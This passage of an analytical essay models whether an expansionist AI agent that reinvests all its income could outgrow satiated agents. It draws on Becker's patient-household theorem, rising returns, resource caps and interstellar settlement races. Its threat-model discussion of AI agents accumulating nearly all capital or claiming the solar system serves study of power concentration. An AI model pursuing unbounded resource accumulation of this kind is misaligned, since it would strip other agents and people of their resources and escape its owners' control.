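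American evidence is similar except at the top. *Do the rich really save more*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares households' wealth with their lifetime earnings. Excluding accumulated capital gains, the ratio of wealth to earnings is flat over most of the earnings distribution but higher in the top tenth. Counting future Social Security benefits as wealth raises the ratio mainly in the bottom half. Trammell and Patel, relying on older studies, say that the rich have tended to save more and that this pattern continues all the way up the income distribution.

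If much of the growth in wealth comes from capital gains, reinvestment can be close to automatic. Someone who owns shares and doesn't sell them reinvests the whole increase in their value without making a decision. That favours people who already own a lot, and in the United States the richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half hold 1 per cent. Automatic reinvestment could also help a satiated agent. If its fixed stock were a share fund instead of a warehouse, its wealth would keep growing unless it sold the gains or gave them away, and the expansionist's lead over it would be smaller than the table above suggests.

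To explain why the oldest fortunes haven't absorbed everything, Trammell and Patel blame squandering heirs, and Hanson cites the pattern of rags to riches to rags in three generations, in which people who learn to build wealth fail to pass the habit on to their grandchildren. They describe this pattern but don't measure it. A family that loses 90 per cent of its fortune over sixty years has to spend or lose nearly 4 per cent of it a year beyond what it earns. At a 10 per cent return, that means spending about 14 per cent of the fortune every year, and a few heirs who did so could undo a careful founder's work.

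Some fortunes shrink only because heirs divide them. If each generation splits an estate equally between two children, the largest individual fortune falls by three-quarters in two handovers, even if the family as a whole loses nothing. An agent that divides its holdings among copies with the same goals is like the family as a whole, since the copies together keep everything.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses companies to argue that early accumulation needn't decide who ends up with what. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib think markets tend to move resources to whoever can use them best, and that an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. Governments can also break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the United States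 did with Standard Oil.

I find this more convincing about firms than about owners. Trade alone doesn't make a seller poorer, because the seller gets paid, and an oil magnate can invest the proceeds in whatever replaces oil. The history of Standard Oil is therefore weaker evidence against an expansionist agent that can switch between industries than against one that knows only one business, unless the first agent's returns fall as it grows.

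Trammell and Patel add that new fortunes have often gone to founders and early employees rather than to the biggest investors of the past. They expect this churn to end when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. Splurging would then be the main threat to a fortune, and a family that splurged could hardly recover, because there would be no well-paid work to help it start again. An agent can also lose everything by making risky bets to grow faster. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen to most small investors who try to catch up with the richest.

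### Would AI agents keep it up for longer?

Several things that break up human fortunes don't obviously apply to software. People die, and Hanson notes that they can't easily control those who spend their money afterwards. One of his commenters thinks ageing explains most human impatience, since there is less point in saving for a self who will be old. An AI agent doesn't age that way, but its developer can retire it, or its operator can stop paying for the computers it runs on.

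Exact copying is probably the larger difference. In the 2013 essay, Christiano calls direct control over the next generation's values perhaps the most fundamental change that machine intelligence would bring. A human founder can't ensure that the children will be thrifty, but an expansionist agent can start another instance of the same software. If the copies behave alike, the agent can expand a thousandfold and almost all of the copies will keep reinvesting.

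But an agent that only copied itself for thirty years would be running thirty-year-old software against much newer rivals, and its return would presumably suffer. To stay competitive, it has to build or buy better successors, which wouldn't be copies. It then has the same problem AI developers have now, which is getting a more capable system to want what its maker wants. Crawford similarly points out that altruists who control the development of advanced AI might fail to give it their values. Even identical copies could drift apart in what they want after years of different instructions and memories.

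Small risks add up over repeated replacements. Suppose a lone expansionist agent replaces itself every two years, and each replacement has a 2 per cent chance of not wanting to reinvest. Over the 46 years it needs to overtake a satiated majority, it goes through 23 replacements, and the chance that all of them want to reinvest is 63 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent each time, that chance falls to 9 per cent. Nobody knows which risk figure is nearer the truth. An agent could lower the risk by testing successors carefully before handing over, but testing takes time, which slows its growth.

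Commitment might help sustain reinvestment. Trammell and Patel think it may be much easier to get an AI than a person to commit to a policy, and they expect owners to invest more in ways to restrict what their heirs can do. Family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants who have no right to spend it quickly. How long such arrangements last depends partly on the law. Fee tails, an older device for keeping estates within a family, made it even easier to restrict heirs, but most Western countries abolished them one to two centuries ago.

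A commitment to reinvest also depends on how much control the agent has over its own instructions and assets. If a company owns the agent, the company can change the instructions or take the profits as dividends. Even an agent willing to reinvest for a thousand years could do so only as long as its current and future owners allowed it.

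## Returns that fall, hold or rise with size

An agent that reinvests for fifty years will own far more capital at the end than at the start, and the later machines may earn less than the earlier ones did. At a 10 per cent return, expansionists need 92 years to grow from a 1 per cent share to half if the other agents reinvest half their income. If the return falls to 2 per cent, they need 460 years. If returns instead rise as the economy grows, they need less time.

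### Why extra capital has earned less

Capital here means everything productive except labour, from a barber's scissors to a power station. As long as production needs workers, each extra unit of capital per worker adds less output than the last, just as a carpenter with two hammers has little use for a third, so the interest that owners can earn falls. Wages rise because workers have more equipment to use in each hour of work.

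Owners can even make themselves poorer as a group by saving more. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own the oases in a desert. If 100 units of water sell for $3 each and doubling the supply cuts the price to $1, the owners' combined income drops from $300 to $200, while buyers gain. A single owner may still profit from digging another well, so owners keep digging.

How far this goes depends on how readily firms can swap capital for labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour. Capital's share of total income grows as capital accumulates if the elasticity is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1.

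The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the figure had been above 1 for centuries, so that unequal saving kept making incomes more unequal. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital doesn't replace labour that easily. They also point out that capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent despite an enormous build-up of capital, which would be a coincidence if firms could easily replace workers with capital.

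But this correction applies to incomes, not ownership. Suppose one family owned all the capital in a country where capital earns 30 per cent of income. It would still receive less than half as much as the workers. Falling returns limit what such a family can earn, but they don't obviously stop it from buying everything.

### The most patient household

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked what happens when families that last forever discount the future at different rates. A discount rate of 5 per cent means a pleasure next year counts for about 5 per cent less than the same pleasure today. He conjectured that society would end up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

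Half a century later, Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. His model has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household lives on its wages.

Falling returns slow everybody's growth, but they also lead impatient households to give up their capital. If one household has a discount rate of 2 per cent and another has 5 per cent, both gain by postponing some spending while capital is scarce and returns are 8 per cent. Their saving adds capital, which lowers the return. Once it drops below 5 per cent, it no longer compensates the impatient household for waiting, so that household spends more than its income and sells capital to the patient one. The patient household keeps adding capital until the return falls to 2 per cent. By then the impatient household has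 none left to sell, and the patient one simply maintains what it has.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Every household lives forever, foresees prices correctly and keeps the same discount rate however rich it gets.
- One household is more patient than all the others.
- Each household treats the return as given, even if it owns most of the capital.
- Nobody can borrow against future wages.

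The oddest condition is that households treat the return as given, because a household that owned nearly everything would notice that its own saving was lowering the return on all its capital. It might stop saving while the return was still above 2 per cent, and that could give slightly less patient households a reason to keep some capital. A household that grew less patient as it got richer might also stop early.

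Dropping the ban on borrowing makes the result more unequal. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* (Becker, Borissov and Dubey, 2015) lets households borrow against their wages from a limited number of future periods. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and holds everyone else's debt. The further ahead the other households can borrow, the less they can spend, because more of their wages goes on interest. Total consumption stays the same, so the most patient household's share grows.

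Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that an economy reaches this steady state if households adjust their saving continuously. From some finite date onwards, the most patient household owns everything. If households decide once a period, the proof fails. The other households must still run out of capital repeatedly, but they may later regain some, and in one example even the most patient household repeatedly runs out.

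None of these proofs gives a number of years. Ramsey remarked that an economy can't save much in a short time, so it might need centuries to reach equilibrium even if everyone had the same discount rate. Newcomers may matter too, since people will presumably keep starting new AI agents. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, adds a steady inflow of households with no wealth. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient households still own all the capital or some less patient ones keep part of it.

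### Which bounded agents lose their capital

The theorem covers an impatient agent whose discount rate is above the return. It doesn't cover an agent that always saves a fixed share of its income, because that agent never sells capital, however low the return gets. The two behave similarly while returns are high, but the impatient one sells capital when returns fall.

The theorem also doesn't cover satiated agents. Becker's households always benefit from spending more, so an impatient one has a motive to sell capital. An agent that already has all it wants gains nothing by selling capital to spend more today, whatever its discount rate. Suppose ninety-nine such agents hold 99 units in total and never sell, and the return falls to the patient owner's discount rate of 2 per cent when the economy has 400 units. The patient owner then stops accumulating at 301 units, and the ninety-nine permanently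 keep about a quarter of all capital. With constant returns, their share would keep shrinking towards zero.

Ramsey's paper assumed that a finite income would give any family the greatest enjoyment it could have, and that the family would then stop saving. Every thrifty family, meaning one whose discount rate is below the interest rate, reaches that income, so his upper class can have many members. A single owner emerges only if patient families keep wanting more.

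Falling returns can still hurt a satiated agent that lives on the yield of its stock. Suppose the archive agent from the opening example pays for $80,000 of upkeep a year out of $1 million at 8 per cent. At 2 per cent the same stock yields $20,000, and the agent would need $4 million to cover its costs. If it can't save that much in time, it has to shrink the archive or spend some of its capital. A pure expansionist would push the return lower than the patient household does, because it has no discount rate at which it stops. It would keep investing until another machine yielded nothing beyond its own wear and tear. The warehouse agent could tolerate that, as long as the warehouse earned enough to replace what wore out.

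### When production no longer needs workers

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would stop returns from falling as capital accumulates. By full automation they mean that machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production wouldn't depend on them. Robot factories could build more robot factories, and the ten-thousandth would earn roughly what the first one did. Output would be proportional to capital, and the share of income that goes to capital's owners would approach 100 per cent, compared with 20 to 40 per cent when production depends on workers.

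Impatient agents do better in absolute terms in this world than in Becker's. The economist Hayashi notes that at a constant interest rate, households split into those whose wealth grows without limit and those that sink to subsistence. An agent only needs a discount rate below the return to be in the growing group, even if others are more patient.

Suppose the return stays at 10 per cent and each household spends a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate, which is the best policy under one common assumption about preferences. Wealth then grows at 8 per cent a year for the household with a 2 per cent discount rate, and at 5 per cent for the one with a 5 per cent discount rate. If the more patient household starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, it takes 153 years to reach half. By then the less patient household is about two thousand times richer than when it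 began.

In Trammell and Patel's account, an owner who ends up with almost all wealth must start out rich, save more than others, keep doing so, and take the right amount of risk. Their benchmark for risk is the Kelly rule, which is to stake whatever share of wealth maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that doubles the stake with a 60 per cent chance and loses it otherwise, that share is a fifth each round, and wealth then grows by about 2 per cent a round in the long run. An agent that stakes half its wealth gains 10 per cent a round on average, but a few very lucky runs account for that average, and its typical fortune shrinks by over 3 per cent a round.

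An expansionist that cared only about its average wealth would stake everything in every round and have a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving ten. So an insatiable agent may be unlikely to end up owning the world unless it is also careful. If some owners roughly follow the Kelly rule, and everyone has the same saving rate and opportunities, those owners will tend to accumulate nearly all the wealth. For any share below 100 per cent, the probability that they together hold at least that much approaches one over time.

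Large owners have better investment opportunities, though. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel add that the share of US corporate capital in privately held firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into, has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They concede that AI might make it easier to pool small savings or to value such firms, which would narrow the gap in returns. If it doesn't, an expansionist that starts small is at a disadvantage. For example, if it earns 6 per cent and reinvests everything, it grows only as fast as large owners who earn 12 per cent and reinvest half.

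### Objections to the constant-returns case

Several economists and commentators soon replied to the essay. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks a labour share of zero requires extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, so that nobody has a comparative advantage in anything, or capital must accumulate without limit, which requires its return to stay above a hurdle however much capital already exists.

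The hurdle is depreciation plus the return savers want for waiting, which is perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. Fast progress makes machines better substitutes for people, but it also raises depreciation by making older machines obsolete sooner. If depreciation is 30 per cent and savers want 3 per cent, accumulation continues only while capital yields more than 33 per cent a year before depreciation. If the yield falls below that, capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 per cent, with labour earning the rest.

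This is a good reason to doubt that labour income would vanish, but a weaker objection to the claim about who owns the capital. If accumulation stops because the return has fallen to what savers require, the economy is back in the situation Becker analysed, where the most patient household ends up with all the capital. Other agents and people would still earn wages, unlike in Trammell and Patel's world.

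Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion of Trammell and Patel's essay follows from its premises but disputes the premises. He thinks the essay assumes that humans will keep owning most capital, that they can make sensible decisions about it when AI systems far outmatch them, and that others will respect property claims of any size. If AI systems are allowed to own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to the systems that someone has told to pursue them. A commenter on the essay expects the same, arguing that rapid change creates new forms of capital that human investors can't identify in time.

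This is a serious objection to a forecast about human heirs. For a mixed population of AI agents, it nearly restates the original argument, since a system told to pursue the best returns is an expansionist agent. The doubt about property rights is different, because insecure property rights would threaten the expansionist's holdings too.

A speculative LessWrong post, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, goes further than constant returns. It argues that AI-run companies would never become too big to manage, because the agent in charge can copy itself, so the fastest-growing company would absorb the rest until it owned everything. But the post also assumes that smart agents reach similar conclusions about where to invest, which should bring their returns closer together. And if owners trade their shares at a fair price, a merger doesn't change their relative stakes, so one company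 could own the whole economy while its shareholders held the same fractions as before.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Forethought's post on whether one country could outgrow the rest, by the researcher Tom Davidson, considers rising returns. After AGI, a country could turn output into more labour by building AI systems and robots, and that labour would produce more output. Davidson thinks this loop could make growth superexponential, so that a bigger economy grows at a higher percentage rate, although he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. His illustration makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy:

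growth rate = k × Y,

where Y is output and k is a growth coefficient that reflects both technology and how much the economy reinvests. Starting from output Y0, this gives

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1 / (kY0), and output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the formula must fail before then. But if two economies have the same k, the one with the larger initial output approaches its limit sooner.

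Suppose two closed economies start with 60 and 40 units of output and k is 1/600. At first, the larger one grows at 10 per cent a year and the smaller one at 6.7 per cent. The larger economy's output would become infinite at year 10, and the smaller one's at year 15.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
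| 8 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Neither side saves more or invents anything the other lacks. With constant returns the split would have stayed at 60 to 40, but here the gap between their growth rates widens from 3 percentage points to 83 by year 9. Most of the change comes late and needs extraordinary growth. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to pull far ahead this way, and he finds it plausible that advanced technology could eventually allow doublings within weeks. Trammell is more hesitant. In a note in his essay with Patel, he suspects that the arrival of new kinds of goods might slow or even block the acceleration, though probably not permanently.

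A small expansionist minority lacks the advantage of size. If one agent has 1 unit and ninety-nine others pool their 99 units in a single economy, with the same k on both sides, the lone agent grows by less than 1 per cent while the pool grows tenfold. The lone agent's share falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The lone agent diverges first only if its k × 1 exceeds the pool's k × 99, so its growth coefficient k must be more than 99 times the pool's. If both sides have the same technology and k is proportional to the reinvestment rate, a pool that reinvests 2 per cent of its income diverges before an agent that reinvests all of its own. A pool of satiated agents that invest nothing has a k of zero, so the lone agent outgrows it however small the agent is. With an initial growth rate of 10 per cent, the agent would pass the pool's combined 99 units in just under ten years, compared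 with 46 years at a constant return.

### Trade and copied technology

All of this treats each side as a closed economy, but real countries trade. Davidson raises this as the first objection to his own argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. He considers that attainable, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

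No country can yet make everything it needs. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and a sudden break in trade would be very costly. Davidson replies that a leader could separate gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms. A country with most of the world's output might manage that, but an AI agent with a million dollars can't build its own chip industry, so it has to buy its hardware and electricity from the economy it is trying to outgrow.

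He also worries that exclusion would set a precedent. If 51 of a hundred equal parties shut out the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties who foresee this may refuse to join the first exclusion, unless a shared ideology, a government or some binding commitment holds the winners together. Bounded agents have little to gain from shutting anyone out, so a pool of them might be fairly stable, but they may also never bother to exclude the expansionist.

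Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to make discoveries, and others can copy them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model partly on American training techniques. If American companies led in AI, they would still want to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. In his example, American AI systems direct workers in Germany to build better robots in existing plants there, so the new robots are in Germany too. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself.

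Copying evens out returns but doesn't change how much each agent saves. An expansionist that trades with everyone and has no secrets can therefore still gain on the others, and in that case rising returns help it. Suppose all hundred agents belong to one economy, and everyone's return starts at 10 per cent and rises in proportion to the size of that economy. The expansionist reinvests all of its income and the others reinvest half. Its percentage growth rate is always twice theirs, so its holdings quadruple whenever theirs double. By the time it matches the other 99 combined, their holdings have grown 99-fold and its own have grown 9,801-fold.

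The expansionist takes 92 years to reach half the total at a constant 10 per cent return, and about 19 years with the rising return. In the rising case, it has only 11 per cent after 18 years, and the rest of its rise requires returns that climb from 130 per cent a year to nearly 2,000 per cent. In both cases, the economy must grow to 196 times its original size before the expansionist holds half. If returns fall to zero once the economy has grown tenfold, the expansionist's share stops at about 8.5 per cent.

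## Limited resources and what the bounded agents keep

If total resources can only grow tenfold, an expansionist agent that reinvests everything ends up with about 8.5 per cent of the total when the other agents reinvest half. If the others are satiated and never grow, it ends up with 90 per cent. A limit on growth can therefore protect the majority or do very little for it, depending on how much of the growth the others take and whether they keep what they already have.

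### The cap on the expansionist's share

An agent can bring unused resources into use, such as sunlight nobody collects, or it can acquire resources that somebody else holds. If satiated agents keep their stock and nobody takes it from them, only unused resources are available to the expansionist. Its share then can't exceed

1 − (bounded holdings / total resources).

In the opening example, the bounded agents hold 99 of the 100 units. The table shows the expansionist's highest possible share as the total grows, and how long it takes to reach that share growing at 10 per cent a year.

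| Growth in total resources | Expansionist's highest share | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 34% | 39 |
| Twofold | 51% | 46 |
| Tenfold | 90% | 68 |
| Hundredfold | 99% | 92 |
| Thousandfold | 99.9% | 115 |

The expansionist's share passes half once the total has doubled, but reaches 99 per cent only when the total has grown a hundredfold. Because of the same cap, the patient owner in the previous section stopped at about three-quarters of all capital when its satiated neighbours never sold.

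The cap is looser if some agents do sell. A sale at a fair price doesn't change anyone's share at first, but the seller's share falls once it spends the payment. Suppose the ninety-nine are 33 satiated, 33 impatient and 33 short-horizon agents. The expansionist sells the impatient agents services in exchange for land. When the short-horizon agents' tasks end, it buys their hardware, and their owners spend the money. Without any growth in the total, it could eventually hold 67 of the 100 units, all but the 33 that the satiated agents refuse to sell.

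### When the room runs out first

Bounded agents that grow slowly also use up some of the available resources. Suppose the expansionist grows at 5 per cent and everyone else at 3, and total resources can grow a thousandfold. The population reaches that limit after about 213 years, when the expansionist has about 42 per cent. With continued growth it would have reached half 17 years later, but it never will if every agent keeps what it has once the limit is reached.

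To see how much room the expansionist needs, let a be its growth rate and b the growth rate of the rest. From a 1 per cent share, it draws level after ln 99 / (a − b) years. By then the rest have multiplied their holdings by 99^(b / (a − b)), and the total is twice what they hold. The total must therefore grow by a factor of

1.98 × 99^(b / (a − b)).

| Growth of the rest, relative to the expansionist's | Room needed for the expansionist to reach half |
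|---|---|
| Zero | 2-fold |
| One-fifth | 6-fold |
| Half | 196-fold |
| Three-fifths | 1,950-fold |
| Four-fifths | 190 million-fold |

How much room the expansionist needs to reach half of the total depends on the ratio of the two growth rates, not their absolute size. If automation doubled both rates, the expansionist would reach half in half the time but would need the same amount of room. The majority can therefore remain a majority by growing nearly as fast as the expansionist until the room runs out.

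Growth could resume, though, if a government repealed a limit on data centres or a new technology made more energy available. In the 5-against-3 example, one more doubling of the total would take the expansionist past half. Impatient agents might also start selling when returns fall near the limit, as they do in Becker's model. The expansionist's share would then keep rising even after the total had stopped growing.

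### Claims on unused resources

The room for growth may be much more than a thousandfold. In Forethought's post on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Collecting all of the sun's energy could raise output about a billionfold, if raw materials didn't run short. That is 30 doublings, or 30 years of growth for an economy that doubles every year. With that much room, the expansionist in the 5-against-3 example would end up with a 99.6 per cent share after about 500 years.

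Davidson's main concern is who gets to claim these resources. A country could outgrow the world by claiming resources nobody owns yet, such as the high seas and especially the sun's energy in space. A temporary technological, economic or military lead might let it claim the whole solar system. It would then control more than 99.9 per cent of all resources without taking anything from another country, and it could plausibly go on to secure resources beyond the solar system.

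Davidson doubts that a country could claim so much more than its existing share. If the United States produced 60 per cent of world output, it might claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, particularly if other countries realised that they would otherwise be powerless. Claims in proportion to size would leave everyone's share unchanged. But the first country to arrive might have a large advantage, or the United States might persuade others not to resist by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. He doesn't try to settle the question.

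Even proportional claims could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose superexponential growth has given one country 90 per cent of world output. Once it reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, other countries could normally catch up by adopting the same technology. But if countries divide up the solar system in proportion to output while the leader is still at 90 per cent, the others can't catch up this way, because the leader owns 90 per cent of the energy.

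Davidson's doubt assumes that rivals want a share of space. A country with 40 per cent of world output would presumably send something into space, but ninety-nine satiated agents have no reason to. The expansionist could then claim the solar system despite starting with only 1 per cent of resources. The satiated agents would keep all their original resources, but these would be only about a billionth of the new total. If they claimed space in proportion to their resources, the expansionist would get only 1 per cent of it. The outcome therefore depends on whether agents claim something they have no use for. Their owners or governments might do it for them, preferably early, because proportional claims preserve the shares that exist when the claims are made.

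### Why compound growth ends in space

After the solar system, further growth requires travel, and nothing travels faster than light. A civilisation spreading in all directions at speed v has reached a volume of

(4/3) × π × (vt)³

after t years. This volume grows by about 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent in year 100 but only 0.3 per cent in year 1,000. Reinvesting more can't keep the percentage up, because the frontier can't move any faster.

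Small advantages also stop compounding. If two civilisations start far apart and never meet, and one expands 1 per cent faster, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.01³, or about 3 per cent, even after a million years. On Earth, a gap of 1 percentage point in annual growth would multiply the ratio between two agents' holdings by 22,000 in a thousand years. A head start also matters less over time. If two civilisations expand at the same speed and one starts ten years earlier, it has eight times the other's volume 20 years after it starts, but only 3 per cent more after 1,000 years.

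Competition for the same destinations is much harsher. If two fronts leave from the same place, the faster one reaches everything first. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two such groups with the same mature technology and concludes that the one with more resources wins unless the other surprises it. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster.

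Fronts that start a short distance apart are an intermediate case. Suppose the slower front starts 10 light-years from a rival that travels 1 per cent faster, and probes can fly through each other's territory. The slower front arrives first only within a sphere about 1,000 light-years across. The faster one gets everything outside that sphere, including most of our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years wide.

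The smaller the difference in speed, the larger the sphere the slower side gets. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can ever travel, to about 15 billion light-years in Sandberg's figures. If two fronts start 10 light-years apart and their speeds differ by less than roughly one part in 1.5 billion, the faster one cannot surround the slower before both reach that limit.

Reinvestment can still decide the early part of a race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with four-fifths of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to go directly, but it can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources to launch faster probes. To overtake the richer group, it has to gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than 40. Sandberg calls the richer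 group's choice a major strategic mistake because it could have claimed the nearby systems first. A bounded majority that launched once and then rested would make the same mistake.

### Hanson's race for the frontier

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) gives the most detailed account of such a race. He imagines colonists sending out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as star systems, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied oases, so whoever lands first gets them. Colonies differ in what they want and choose their own strategies, and the process continues long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

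If colonists at the front can still increase in number at their current speed, some of them could give up part of that increase to move faster, perhaps by launching earlier or building seeds that take more resources. They pull ahead and become the new front, where the same choice arises. This continues until the front is moving so fast that its colonists have no growth left to give up. At that speed, an average of just one seed launched from each oasis survives to settle another.

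This kind of selection doesn't require anyone to value speed for its own sake. Colonists who prefer to stay and build fall behind, so the front consists of descendants of those who kept moving. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson similarly expects that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate will be outnumbered.

Colonization at the front is extremely wasteful. If only one seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving the danger per light-year raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. A million of the tougher seeds, or a thousand of the toughest, would therefore produce as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones, so colonists will use almost any amount of resources for protection. Later generations tend to fall further behind the front. They stay longer at each oasis and care less about being near the front,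 but if they keep their ancestors' preferences, they still try to catch up.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that take too long to yield anything useful, which may include most of a star's light and mass. He suggests that a wave of such colonists could have passed our solar system and left it alone. A bounded agent might similarly survive if its stock yielded too little, too slowly, to be worth taking. The archive agent could perhaps continue for a very long time around a dim star.

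But a second, slower wave could follow the first and use the resources it had no time to use. At 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would eventually cover about half as much volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. Hanson considers the neglect of slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He also leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies, as well as possible changes in what colonists want.

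In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. Hanson (2008) puts more weight on the starting conditions, arguing that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and that selection takes over if they don't coordinate.

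Sandberg disagrees that fast settlement has to use up most resources. Hanson's colonists make many short trips, which gives selection many generations to work on, while Sandberg considers much longer trips with few generations in between. He also finds that launching at top speed takes fairly few resources compared with the space it makes reachable, because the volume available to harvest grows with the cube of its radius. To give probes 100 million times the kinetic energy they have at 87 per cent of light speed, a civilisation would need to harvest a region only about 464 times as wide, and the solar system alone can supply the slower launches. Dust, gas and radiation would probably stop probes from going that fast.

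If Sandberg is right, settlers can race at full speed and still keep most of their resources for other purposes. Saving an extra tenth of one's income, which was decisive under compound growth, would then hardly affect the outcome. He makes an exception for two rivals already at maximum speed, who may launch huge numbers of extra probes in the hope that one arrives first. He also warns that groups lose the ability to coordinate as they spread out, so they need to agree on rules before they lose contact. He estimates that using resources too early could reduce their potential by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

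### Locusts and defended claims

Most of Hanson's racers would be better off if everyone slowed down, so they have something to gain from an agreement to race more slowly and waste less. The locust-like agents in Carlsmith's talk don't, because they use resources only to keep growing. Another settler would want to build something in a new galaxy, but locusts might burn nearly all of it to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster.

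How much the locusts gain by burning a galaxy for speed depends on where their rivals start. A 1 per cent speed advantage is decisive against a rival that leaves from the same place, but it gives them only 3 per cent more volume than a distant rival, which still has its galaxies to use. If top speed takes only a small part of the available resources, as Sandberg argues, burning the rest adds little. A settler that wants to build cities can race as fast as the locusts and build them later, which is the idea behind strategy-stealing. The extra instructions its probes must carry would weigh almost nothing. But the settler must be patient enough to stick to the plan for a very long time, and a satiated agent wouldn't enter the race.

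Locusts are more dangerous to a satiated agent that has resources they can consume. The cap on the expansionist's share assumes that nobody takes the satiated agents' resources, so it depends on whether those agents can defend them. Carlsmith worries that satiated agents might face an arms race against opponents who enjoy building weapons and won't agree to stop.

One reader of the talk replied that defence would probably be easier than attack, and put the chance at about 80 per cent. Attackers must send forces across enormous distances, whereas the first to arrive can spend a small part of what it finds on protection. The reader also estimated that completely unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value on average, though both numbers are intuitions. Defence could turn out to be harder than the reader expects, because the most efficient structures in space may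 be easy targets, since they can't dodge, and attackers might be able to set off destructive chain reactions, such as making stars explode. The reader raised both of these doubts.

Sandberg assumes that claims are safe because a defender can threaten to destroy its resources before an invader gets them. The invader would then have used up resources on the attack and gained nothing. This deters an agent that wants the resources, but he acknowledges that it may not deter one with some other goal. The threat is also awkward for the archive agent, which would have to destroy the archive it exists to preserve. Still, a small agent can deter a large one without being able to defeat it. If an attacker must use up two units of resources to take one, and it only wants to grow, it should leave the small agent alone, even if the attacker owns a million units.

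This argument is much weaker on Earth. Agents whose computers share a building or a power grid can't rely on distance to protect them, so they would need law or some other protection.

### Loud and quiet civilisations

A more recent model describes what happens if a few civilisations spread through space and most don't, though nobody has observed one spreading. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call civilisations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control. Civilisations that lack at least one of these features are "quiet". One that chooses to stay at home counts as quiet, but a quiet civilisation isn't necessarily satiated, since it may have died out.

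In the model, loud civilisations appear at random places and become more likely to appear as the universe ages. They all expand at the same speed until they meet. The paper estimates the model's three adjustable numbers from the history of life on Earth, the date humans appeared and the absence of visible alien regions in the sky. It finds that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

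These figures allow quiet civilisations to be far more common than loud ones. Under the paper's middle estimates, we should expect even one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy's past only if there are over ten thousand quiet civilisations for every loud one. For one to be active there now, the ratio would have to be over ten million, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. The loud ones still end up with all of space in the model, because quiet civilisations leave the rest of it free, however many there are. Hanson and colleagues remark that a few exceptions could have "a vastly disproportionate impact on the universe".

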